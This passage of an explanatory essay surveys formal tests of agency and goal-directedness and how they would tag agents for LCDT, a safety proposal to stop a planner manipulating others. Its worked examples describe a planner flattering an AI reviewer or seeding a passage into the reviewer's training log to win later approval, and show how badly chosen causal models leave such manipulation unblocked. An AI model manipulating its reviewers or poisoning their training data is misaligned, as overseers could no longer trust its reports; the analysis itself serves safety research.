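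*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adapts some of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the whole path. A goal is more useful for describing the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

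### Comparing two descriptions of the same path

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation in which an observer compares two descriptions of a system. A device description is a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for achieving it.

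1. List the possible device rules and the possible goals, and give each a prior weight.
2. Work out how probable the observed actions are under each rule and each goal, allowing for some rate of error.
3. Average over the rules to get the probability of the actions if the system is a device, and over the goals to get their probability if it is an agent.
4. Combine the two averages by Bayes' rule, starting from even odds:

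P(agent given actions) = P(actions if agent) / [P(actions if agent) + P(actions if device)]

The experiments use a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle follows paths chosen by the experimenter. The possible goals are the four balloons. The device rules depend on the triangle's last move and what is directly in front of it. The table shows how badly each description fits each path, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under that description. A score that is lower by 2.3 means that the description makes the path ten times as probable.

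| Path | Misfit as device | Misfit as agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 1 |
| Changing target midway | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 1 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The results mostly match intuition, and the indirect route shows that a system can count as an agent without being efficient. But the results depend on which goals the observer allows for. For the path that changes target, Orseau and colleagues used an agent description that lets the goal change midway. With a fixed goal, the misfit was 92.1, so the device description would have fit better.

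### Few options and lucky fits

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, any description of its behaviour is already very short, so a goal cannot shorten it. The mouse, which heads left or right without seeing the cheese, is an extreme case. Suppose it heads right on R days and left on L days, and the device rules depend only on what it sees, which is the same every day. The formulas from the grid experiments then give this record the same probability under both descriptions:

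R! × L! / (R + L + 1)!

The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at one half, whatever it does and however long the observer watches.

The other objection is that the method uses only what a system actually does, so a system that serves a goal by chance can look like an agent. Suppose that rocks come in eight sizes, only one size blocks the pipe, and the observed rock is that size. The device description gives this size a probability of 1/8. The agent description, with blocking the pipe as the only goal, gives it 1/2, because the formula averages over all error rates from 0 to 1. The probability that the rock is an agent is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. An observer who had listed eight goals beforehand, each best served by a different size, would have got 0.5, so the higher figure comes from including only the goal that the rock happens to serve.

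### Scoring the mouse in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues propose a graded score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does. The calculation for a single decision has four steps.

1. Choose a candidate decision and a candidate goal.
2. For each level of success the system could have, find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the system. These policies pick each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain.
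3. Find the β that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess among the n available actions.

As a formula:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ P_β(action) − log₂(1/n)]

Logarithms to base 2 give a score in bits. If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

In the mouse's original environment, heading right is worth 0.70 and heading left 0.30. Changing β can produce any frequency of heading right, so the best prediction matches the mouse's actual frequency, r. The score is then 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r). A mouse that always heads right scores 1 bit, one that heads right 70% of the time scores about 0.12 bits, and one that flips a coin scores 0. A mouse that always heads left also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident,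 but they also mention a variant that would give this mouse a negative score.

MEG compares the goal with random guessing instead of with a device, so it avoids the permanent tie between the two descriptions of the mouse. But it does not exclude the rock. If one size in eight blocks the pipe, the rock's size scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits, three times the maximum for a mouse. MEG guarantees a score of 0 for anything that cannot affect the goal, but the rock's size affects the flow of water.

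Experiments by MacDermott and colleagues show that the score depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. They used a windy grid in which the system has to reach a goal area without going over a cliff. When they enlarged the area from length 1 to length 3, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 (in natural logarithms, summed over all moves), since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. At length 4 the score was 18.9. When they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the moves, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the area and so seemed to be pursuing a narrower goal.

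### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose a round stone took the mouse's place, on a floor that slopes slightly to the right. The stone would start rolling right every day, slip as often as the mouse does, and reach the cheese on 70% of days. Its record would be identical to that of a mouse that always heads right, so any score computed from the record would have to be the same for both.

Suppose the cheese is mostly on the left for half the days, in one long block, so the mouse has time to learn this. The mouse heads left on those days, while the stone still heads right. Scoring each half separately would not help, because the stone would get 1 bit in both. Always taking the worse option scores as highly as always taking the better one.

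The two halves must share one goal and one β. Suppose the model predicts that the system will take the better side with probability b. The stone takes the better side half the time, so the average accuracy of the prediction is ½ log₂ b + ½ log₂(1 − b). This average is highest at b = ½, which is random guessing, so the stone scores 0. The mouse takes the better side every day and scores 1 bit.

How often each environment occurs also affects the score. If the cheese were mostly on the left on only 10% of days, the stone would end up on the better side 90% of the time and score 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on the situations a system meets. They suggest that applying the measure to interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use may fix this, but leave it to future work.

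An observer could still claim that the stone wants to be in the right-hand square. The experimenter can test this by reversing the ice on half the days, so that anything setting off to the right usually slides left. On those days, any advantage of heading right becomes an equally large disadvantage, so the stone scores 0 for every goal that concerns where it ends up or what it gets there. The only goal left is heading right for its own sake. Any system that behaves predictably will score highly for the goal of acting as it does, so the candidate goals have to exclude the system's own actions.

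The same approach works for the rock. Given eight pipes that each need a rock of a different size, it blocks only one. This is no better than chance, so it scores 0 bits. A plumber who picked a suitable rock for each pipe would score the full 3 bits. But an observer who varies the pipes this way no longer relies on a record of behaviour in one environment, and has to run much the same experiments as in the adaptation test.

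### Turning a score into a tag

A planner using LCDT either cuts a link or leaves it, so a designer who starts from a graded score needs a threshold. If the score comes from only one environment, no threshold would separate the human reader from the automatic length check. Both approve one kind of report with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.9. If the two kinds are equally common and the candidate goal can depend on the kind of report, the reader and the check each score 0.40 bits. To tell them apart, the designer would have to test them under a change that only the reader responds to, such as sending approved reports straight to customers.

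A threshold in bits is also harder to reach when there are fewer options, because the maximum score for n options is log₂ n. To reach 0.5 bits, the mouse must take the better side 89% of the time. A shopper choosing among 1,024 products can reach it by picking the best one 10% of the time and otherwise choosing at random. Dividing each score by its maximum would correct for this, but the shopper would then score about 0.05 and probably lose her tag, even though the planner might be able to influence what she buys.

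Orseau and colleagues' method gives a probability, which makes a threshold easier to interpret. If missing an agent does harm M and a false tag does harm F, tagging is better when the probability of an agent exceeds F / (F + M). The random path in the grid had a probability of 0.08, so tagging the triangle would be worthwhile if missing an agent were more than 11.5 times as bad as a false tag. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how bad manipulation is relative to the usefulness a planner loses by ignoring real effects.

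Weakening links in proportion to the score would avoid the threshold, but only a complete cut removes the motive to manipulate. Suppose the planner counts only a fraction w of its real influence on the reader. In the original report example, flattery then gains 3.5w in expected approval and loses 1 in accuracy, so the planner flatters whenever w is above 0.29. If approval is worth 50 instead of 5, it flatters whenever w is above 0.03. For any w above zero, a large enough reward makes manipulation worthwhile.

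Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a threshold would measure anything objective. They argue that such scores indicate only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goals have no definite boundaries. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour may not settle which. This ambiguity matters less for tagging than for explaining the mouse, since LCDT depends on whether the mouse makes a decision, not on exactly what it wants. But the choice of candidate goals can still cause errors. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, a system that strongly pursues something nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score, so a designer relying on that score could miss an agent.

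### Recent measurements on language models

Low scores can also come from lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates ability from effort by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used the abilities it has:

Goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks' heights any number of times, with errors of around 10%. The researchers first recorded how accurately it estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully when building towers. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and its actual towers 16.5 cm, the model would score 0.75.

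The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date.

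*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports more detailed figures for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which had to find its way across grids to a goal square. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. If a system counted as an agent whenever at least 80% of its moves were optimal, this model would be an agent on 11 × 11 grids (84.1%) but not on 13 × 13 grids (79.4%), even though the model and its instructions were the same. Many of its mistakes also made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the grid that the researchers reconstructed from the model's internal activations.

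The stated goal did not explain everything either. When the researchers added a key that had no use, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. A score based only on reaching the goal square would treat this behaviour as error, but it may reflect a weak preference for something else.

A score that adjusts for ability suits tagging better than plain success does, because a planner can deceive a clumsy agent as well as a skilled one. But to calculate it, researchers must specify a goal and break the task into parts, which is much easier for a test they designed themselves than for an unlabelled variable in a learned causal model.

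### Leaving the tags to a learned concept or to human judgement

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests two sources of tags that would not require calculating a score. But even a model that has learned the concept of an agent from human writing might not apply it to every relevant variable when it plans.

In the experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, researchers trained a classifier to read the contents of each grid square from the model's activations. It found the model's own position in 72–100% of cases, depending on the size of the grid, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. The grid's text description already marked the position with its own symbol. In preliminary tests, altering the activations in a single layer at the points where the classifier read them did not change the model's moves. Being able to read a label from a model's activations therefore does not show that the model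 uses it to choose its actions.

A planner that keeps the concept of an agent because it helps with prediction may also stop using it when it no longer helps. Orseau and colleagues stress that whether something is better described as an agent depends on what the observer knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each stance. A planner that could predict a reader from a detailed model of her brain would have little need to consider her beliefs and desires. It might then stop tagging her as an agent just when it had become most capable of manipulating her.

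The other suggestion, training the planner to imitate how people use the intentional stance, avoids this problem because it ties the tags to what human observers find useful. The device description fits the triangle's path, which turns at each wall, far better than a goal does, yet Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. This gives some support to Shimi and Hubinger's expectation that the errors would mostly be false tags.

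But the LCDT post gives no evidence for this expectation, and people who see too many agents overall can still miss particular ones. For example, they may overlook a recommender system that is steering its users' preferences in a way nobody has thought of. Even if people missed only 1% of agents, independently of one another, a causal model with 100 agents would have a 63% chance of containing at least one untagged agent. Orseau and colleagues propose checking how well their method matches human judgements. A similar comparison, using systems whose workings are known, could show how often people miss agents and which ones.

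## A thermostat, a thermometer and a trained network: systems that adapted only while they were being made

People readily say that a thermostat wants to keep a room at 20 °C, and that goal predicts its behaviour well. Whether the thermostat passes the adaptation test depends on whether its surroundings change before or after someone builds it.

A thermostat switches the heater on when the room is below 20 °C and off when it is above. Suppose somebody replaces the heater with a cooling unit on the same switch. At 18 °C the thermostat turns the unit on, the room gets colder, and the unit never goes off. The thermostat still responds to the temperature, but its rule does not change when the effect of switching on is reversed. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count the installed thermostat as an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling unit, they would have built a thermostat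 that switches on above 20 °C. The thermostat together with its creation process, meaning the people and procedures that produced it, does adapt, so the two together are an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

"Discovering Agents" admits that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but argues that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical objects and would find it odd to count a device plus its history as an agent.

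Tom Everitt applied the same reasoning to evolution when he answered Ryan Carey's questions about reflexes and ants. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so in Everitt's view it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat reflects a decision by its designers. He said the same of an ant's decision to fight. He contrasted these cases with "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from the process that made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not. Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed, and they leave open how long an experimenter should wait for a system to adapt. Over thousands of generations, a colony's descendants might adapt to a change that no living ant could.

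### A policy with frozen weights

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions that earn more reward become more likely. Developers often freeze the weights before they deploy the network. Suppose they train a network in the mouse's place, on the original ice, with the cheese on the right 90% of the time. The network cannot see the cheese, and it learns to head right. If the cheese is later mostly on the left, the frozen network keeps heading right unless the developers retrain it.

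Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent, but that the learnt policy in general is not. For a planner that uses LCDT, this verdict determines which links to cut. Imagine that a frozen AI reviewer replaces the human reader of the planner's reports, and that its developers will later retrain it on a log of the reports it has seen. The planner can now influence two things:

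Report → Present verdict → Present bonus

Report → Log → Next training run → Later verdict → Later bonus

Suppose the planner has three options. An honest report is worth 1 for accuracy. A flattering report is worth 0 for accuracy but raises the chance of approval now from 0.2 to 0.9. A seeded report is mostly honest and worth 0.5 for accuracy. It contains a passage that does nothing now but, once in the training data, raises from 0.2 to 0.9 the chance that the next version approves a later report. Each approval is worth 5. The table gives the value of each option under different tags, leaving out any bonus that the planner treats as fixed.

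| What the designer tags | Honest | Flattering | Seeded | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | seeded |
| Present verdict only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | seeded |
| Next training run only | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | flattering |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | honest |

A designer who applies the adaptation test to the deployed reviewer gets the result in the third row. The planner has no reason to tamper with the log because the training run counts as a decision, but it flatters the reviewer because the present verdict does not count as one.

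Whether that matters depends on how the verdict is used. If a person reads it before deciding, her decision has its own tag, so LCDT cuts the link from the verdict to her and the planner no longer gains from flattery. If the verdict releases the money directly, nothing stops the planner from exploiting the reviewer's weaknesses. The planner would then be feeding inputs to a fixed rule, as it would with the length check, but this can still be harmful. A person's policy is often fixed too, over the few minutes in which somebody is misleading her. The robot's false scent of cheese also worked through habits the mouse had already formed, and LCDT exists to remove the motive for that kind of influence.

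The designer could reach the fourth row by taking the reviewer's creation process into account and tagging its verdict as well. But by the same argument, the length check would need a tag, because the office would have built a different check if approval had different consequences, and the thermostat would need one too. A designer who wants to protect the AI reviewer but not the length check needs another way to distinguish them, such as whether the reviewer can still adapt after training.

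### Language models that adapt to what they read

Many language models have fixed weights when people use them, but their behaviour still changes with their context, which has no equivalent in a thermostat. The context is the text the model is processing, including its instructions and the results of its earlier actions.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such models adapt when they work through a computer's command line. The researchers took tasks that a model had already solved, found an assumption the solution depended on, and changed the environment to make that assumption false. For example, they could make the folder where the model saved its results read-only, so that the model had to restore write access before it could finish. The goal and the instructions stayed the same. They kept a changed task only if the old solution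 failed and an adapted one worked.

On the largest of the researchers' three sets of test tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% after the tasks were changed. For the adaptation test, the 53.4% matters more than the drop, which measures how often the models failed to adapt. Successful runs that avoided the change were rare (at most 2.7% of runs), so a system that could only repeat its old method would have failed nearly every time. The 53.4% does not measure how often models would adapt to an arbitrary change, because the researchers also discarded any task that GPT-5.5 never solved in its changed form.

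The adaptation test assumes that agents know about the change. When Singh and colleagues stated the change in the instructions, without advice on what to do, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. Models sometimes recognised the change without revising their strategy. GPT-5.5 recognised it in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar findings from research on games, where models can predict an opponent's next move in words but still fail to adapt to it when they act.

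An experiment in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) resembles the mouse example more closely. On each trial, a language model or a human saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and answered "left" or "right" for a reward. Occasionally, the correct answers for all four words reversed without warning. After a reversal, a learner that memorises each word separately has to make a mistake on every word, while one that has understood the structure can make one mistake and then answer correctly for words it has not yet seen under the new rule.

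In some sessions the language models did this, reaching about 80% accuracy on the trial after the first mistake, compared with over 90% for humans. The 80% overstates their reliability, because Zeng and Wang selected these sessions for above-chance accuracy on that same trial. Such sessions were less common among models than among humans, but more common among larger models. In the remaining sessions, accuracy recovered slowly, as it would in a system that relearns one word at a time.

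The weights did not change in either experiment, so whether the policy changed depends on what counts as the system. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating language-model agents as normal agents, points out that the underlying model remains stateless when context is added. The weights alone are a fixed function from text to output probabilities, so on this view they are like the thermostat. The weights together with the session's text are a different system, and its rule for answering "baf" does change after a reversal. A planner interacts with the running system, so the second description is more relevant to tagging.

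Adaptation through context can also last from one task to the next. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for an agent to learn from repeated work in the same environment. Keeping the agent's experience in context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, a larger gain than either of the two weight-updating methods produced alone. If the AI reviewer kept notes in this way, the planner's seeded passage could affect the next verdict through those notes, without a training run, and a tag on the training run would not prevent this.

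### A change in consequences that had no effect

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, obtained a contrary result. They asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and found that each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as competitions and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The two versions of each prompt differed only in this outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other. A panel of other language models, which did not see the promised outcome, judged which entry was better.

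If the models had treated the ranked outcomes as goals, entries written for a preferred outcome should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models were able to write better entries, since directly asking them to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They did worse when winning would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no sponsor. This is weak evidence that they were weighing consequences, because they could have been reacting to harmful subject matter in a way they learned in training.

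GPT-5.4-mini was tested in both this study and Singh and colleagues', where it succeeded on 61.9% of the changed tasks in the largest set. It adapted when the change affected whether it could complete its task, but not when the change affected what would follow from its success. An experimenter who included only the sponsor's outcome in the causal model would find no terminal edge and classify GPT-5.4-mini's output as a chance node. One who included task success would probably find a terminal edge and classify the same output as a decision. A designer deciding on a tag should give more weight to the positive result, because a system needs only one goal to be an agent.

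A network's ability to adapt depends on its training. Singh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on command-line tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning. It succeeded more often overall, but the gap between its success rates on original and changed tasks widened from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions of those same tasks, the gap was 28.6 points. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a sharper effect in small models trained from scratch on a puzzle. Reinforcement learning could teach them to switch when a familiar action failed, but only if they already sometimes tried the right action. Near the point where such attempts became too rare, each training run taught the model to switch either for every rule or for none. Two models from the same training procedure could therefore get different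 labels, so the designer has to test the finished model rather than rely on knowing how its developers trained it.

On this evidence, a language model that carries context from one step to the next often passes the adaptation test after training has ended, though some models pass far more reliably than others. A designer therefore has good reason to tag such a model's outputs. The case is less clear for a model that reads each report afresh under fixed instructions. The designer could test such a model by adding a sentence to its instructions saying that approved reports now go straight to customers, then checking whether it becomes stricter. If it does, it resembles the human reader more than the length check. However, the planner might also be able to put such a sentence in the report itself, whether or not it is true, and so mislead the model about the consequences of approval.

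### Leaving out the blueprint

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes, even if nobody disagrees about the facts. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer:

Blueprint → Instrument → Correct reading

Suppose that 95% of the time the workshop builds an instrument with the scale on the blueprint, and that a reading is correct if it uses the scale customers expect. The designer draws a Celsius thermometer if customers expect Celsius, and would draw a Fahrenheit one if she knew they had switched. Her rule for choosing a blueprint changes with the rule for what counts as correct, so Algorithm 2 labels Blueprint a decision and Correct reading a utility. The workshop follows the blueprint 95% of the time whichever scale customers expect, so Instrument is a chance node.

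A second modeller leaves out the blueprint, so the rule for Instrument must describe which instruments the workshop produces overall. When customers switch to Fahrenheit, the share of Celsius thermometers falls from 95% to 5%. The rule for Instrument has changed in response to the rule for Correct reading, so Instrument becomes the decision. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction here, because "the rule for Instrument" refers to different things in the two models. They also think the new label is reasonable, since somebody decided to make that kind of thermometer.

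A third modeller includes the blueprint but omits the reading. The designer would still change her blueprint if the workshop began to interpret blueprints differently. In the full model, she no longer does so once the experimenter makes the reading independent of the instrument, which shows that the instrument is only a means. Without the reading in the model, the experimenter can't run this test, so Instrument is classified as a utility.

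| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Instrument | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | chance | utility |
| No blueprint | – | decision | utility |
| No reading | decision | utility | – |

In general, if a model leaves out a decision, the decision label moves to the variables that decision directly affects. If it leaves out a utility, the utility label moves to that utility's direct causes.

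Some of these moves make little difference to LCDT. Suppose a planner wants the instrument to use Fahrenheit. It can send the designer a misleading memo about what customers want or adjust a machine in the workshop. With all three variables in the model, LCDT cuts the link from the memo to Blueprint and leaves the link from the machine to Instrument. Leaving out the reading changes neither link. If the model leaves out the blueprint, both links lead straight to Instrument, which now has the tag, so LCDT cuts both. The planner still has no reason to mislead the designer, but it can no longer foresee what adjusting the machine will do.

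Leaving out different variables would remove the protection. Suppose the planner's reward depends directly on the blueprint, and the model contains the memo, the blueprint and this reward but neither the instrument nor the reading. The model then contains nothing the designer cares about, so no change to its other rules gives her a reason to draw a different blueprint. Blueprint becomes a chance node, and the planner sends the memo whenever the expected net gain is positive.

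The thermometer example also explains why the thermostat gets two different verdicts. In a model that includes the designers' choice of wiring, that choice is the decision and the switch follows its rule. If the model leaves the choice out, the switch is labelled a decision instead. Likewise, adding the training run to a model removes the decision label from a frozen policy's output. This suggests a more precise version of Everitt's idea, in which a proper agent is a system whose actions are still decisions after the modeller adds the process that made it. A language-model agent that adapts in context would meet this definition, but the thermostat would not.

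But the modeller can also make the context a variable. The language model's changed behaviour then appears as a fixed rule's response to different text, and its output may no longer be labelled a decision. A person's decisions could lose that label too if her memories were added to the causal model.

### Whether a safety rule can depend on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that agency is relative to a frame. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. In their view, each of these four properties requires a prior commitment, and together the commitments make up the frame. An observer could draw the boundary of a learning system around a whole neural network or only around its last few layers. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' admission that the result depends on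 the choice of variables. For goals, they point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be said to have the goal of doing so. Adaptation raises a question similar to the dispute over frozen weights, because a fixed policy adapts whenever its input changes if any change in output counts, but never adapts if the rule itself has to change.

They call these choices arbitrary. If they are right, this looks like a serious problem for a safety rule. A designer could choose variables that include no agents and apply LCDT without making any cuts. The designer could then truthfully report that the planner had no incentive to influence any agent in its model, but this would not protect the people outside the model.

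The argument doesn't fully establish that the choice is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues describe it as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Their examples show that several frames are available for the same system, but not that all of them suit a given purpose equally well. They leave open how to choose a frame, and mention predictive or explanatory usefulness as one possible principle. A designer who uses tags to prevent manipulation needs a model that includes the people and systems the planner can reach, along with enough of what they care about for the test to detect their decisions. The model with only the memo, the blueprint and the planner's reward is a bad one for that purpose.

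Once someone has chosen the variables, they no longer control the results of the experiments, such as whether the share of Celsius thermometers falls when customers switch. A guarantee that depends on a frame can therefore still be informative if the designer states the frame. For the AI reviewer, she would have to say whether the model includes the next training run, whether the reviewer keeps notes between reports, how she informed it of changes, and how long she waited for it to adapt. Another person could then point out a missing variable and repeat the test with it included. The designer could also try several frames and tag every variable that comes out as a decision in any of them. For the reviewer, this would give the last row of the table, where the planner is honest, but it would also falsely tag devices such as the thermostat.

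This remedy works much less well if the planner learns its own causal model. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use variables they know how to measure and set, and whose values do not logically exclude one another. The variables in a learned model may not meet these conditions. The planner may also replace them as it learns, for instance by merging the designer and her workshop into one variable. The designer would then have to find out which variables the planner was using and test them again. Until she did, her statement of the frame would describe a model the planner no longer used.

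## An actor and its critic, a company and its staff: how many agents a system contains

When a planner merges a designer and her workshop into one variable, it may change how many agents its model contains. Modeling the parts of an apparently single agent separately can change the number in the other direction. This can go wrong with actor-critic learners, a common design in reinforcement learning. An analyst who mislabels either the actor or the critic will conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the things it is trying to control.

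### Two agents inside one learner

Suppose an actor-critic system controls a greenhouse vent. The actor opens or closes the vent, and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. The vent affects whether the greenhouse is warm, and the plants grow better when it is. The reward is 1 if they grow and 0 if they don't. Kenton and colleagues model this kind of system with six variables, which for the greenhouse would be:

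- Action (A): the actor's choice, open or closed
- Estimates (Q): the critic's table, with an expected reward for each action
- State (S): warm or cool
- Reward (R): 1 or 0
- Prediction (Y): the table's entry for the action the actor took, Q(A)
- Score (W): the accuracy of that prediction, −(R − Y)²

Action → State → Reward → Score

Action → Prediction → Score

Estimates → Prediction

The actor follows the critic's predictions, so its utility is Prediction, while the critic's utility is Score. Neither has Reward as its utility.

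Suppose the greenhouse is warm with probability 0.2 when the vent is open and 0.9 when it is closed, and the plants grow with probability 0.8 in the warm and 0.1 in the cool. Accurate estimates are then:

Open: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

Closed: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

The actor closes the vent. If a heatwave reverses the vent's effect, so that opening it warms the greenhouse, the critic's two estimates swap and the actor opens the vent. But if an experimenter holds the estimates at their old values during the heatwave, the actor keeps closing the vent. The critic's rule therefore responds directly to the rule for State, while the actor's rule responds only through the critic. The terminal edges run from the rule for Prediction to the actor's policy and from the rule for Score to the critic's policy. Algorithm 2, which turns terminal edges into labels, uses these edges to correctly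 identify two agents.

An analyst might mistakenly treat the critic as the only agent and Action as a chance node, a plausible error that Kenton and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with pointing out. In that graph, the only directed path from the critic's decision to its utility runs from Estimates through Prediction to Score. Because State and Reward are not on that path, the critic has no incentive to influence them, by the criterion that Everitt and colleagues proved for models with one decision. The graph contains no other agent, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to warm the greenhouse or make the plants grow. In fact, the system closes the vent because warmth helps the plants, and it would open the vent if cold helped them instead.

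The mistaken graph leaves out the actor's adaptation to the critic. The actor adapts over many rounds, through its policy, so no arrow between the ordinary variables represents the adaptation.

Labelling both agents does not solve the whole problem. State is not on the path from Action to Prediction either, so an analyst who applied the single-agent criterion to each agent in turn would get the same wrong answer twice. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a system like this needs a concept of incentives designed for several agents, which would capture the influence that actor and critic exert together. Alternatively, the analyst can use a coarser graph with one agent:

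Action → State → Reward

| Graph | Decisions | Utilities | Apparent incentive to influence State and Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | Action, Estimates | Prediction, Score | single-agent criterion does not apply |
| Critic only | Estimates | Score | none |
| Coarse, one agent | Action | Reward | yes |

### When one agent is an accurate summary of two

Kenton and colleagues describe the coarse graph as accurate but do not prove that it is. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove it in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They treat the coarse model as a summary of the detailed one and ask whether it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. An analyst can change a rule in the detailed model, work out the result and summarise it, or can translate the change into the coarse model and work out the result there. The summary is valid only if both methods give the same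 probabilities for every change that the translation covers. They prove a strong form of validity, which also requires every possible setting of the coarse model's rules to correspond to a change an experimenter could make in the detailed model.

In the greenhouse, a single agent that wants plant growth would compare the expected growth with the vent open and with it closed. An accurate critic's table contains the same two numbers, so both models predict the same action for every possible rule for State and Reward.

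The proof relies on the critic having accurate estimates for both actions, which the utility in the detailed model does not guarantee. Score penalises only the estimate for the action the actor took. Suppose the actor always opens the vent, and the table correctly lists 0.24 for opening it but wrongly lists 0.1 for closing it. The critic can't improve its score, and the actor has no reason to switch. The greenhouse therefore stays cool, whereas a single agent pursuing plant growth would close the vent. A system that sometimes tries each action at random would discover the error.

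The choice of graph also affects a planner outside the system. Suppose the planner uses LCDT and benefits when the vent opens. If the designer uses the coarse graph, Action is tagged, and LCDT cuts every route by which the planner could influence it, including any through the critic. If the designer uses the critic-only graph, only the critic's decision is tagged, so the planner still has a reason to feed the actor false information directly.

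Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not an agent, except in a trivial sense, if the rules for its parts never respond to changes in any other rule and the coarse model keeps all the information in the variables that directly affect the group. In the trivial sense, everything is an agent, because any behaviour is optimal for a goal that is satisfied equally whatever happens. A hundred automatic length checks, for example, do not become an agent just by being grouped together.

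The condition about information is necessary because a coarse description can make a fixed rule appear to adapt. Suppose a model records the topic of each report but not its length. If the office's writers start producing shorter reports on finance, the length check passes more of them. In the model, the check's rule would appear to have become more lenient for finance reports.

### Two agents that share a goal

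Algorithm 2 can also merge agents by mistake. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it does not know. The human makes two decisions with those preferences in mind, and the robot makes two decisions after seeing what the human did. All four decisions affect one utility, which the human and the robot share. Kenton and colleagues show that Algorithm 1 produces the right arrows for this game, but Algorithm 2 assigns all four decisions to one agent because it groups decisions by the utility they share. That grouping does work for a single learner that makes two decisions in a row.

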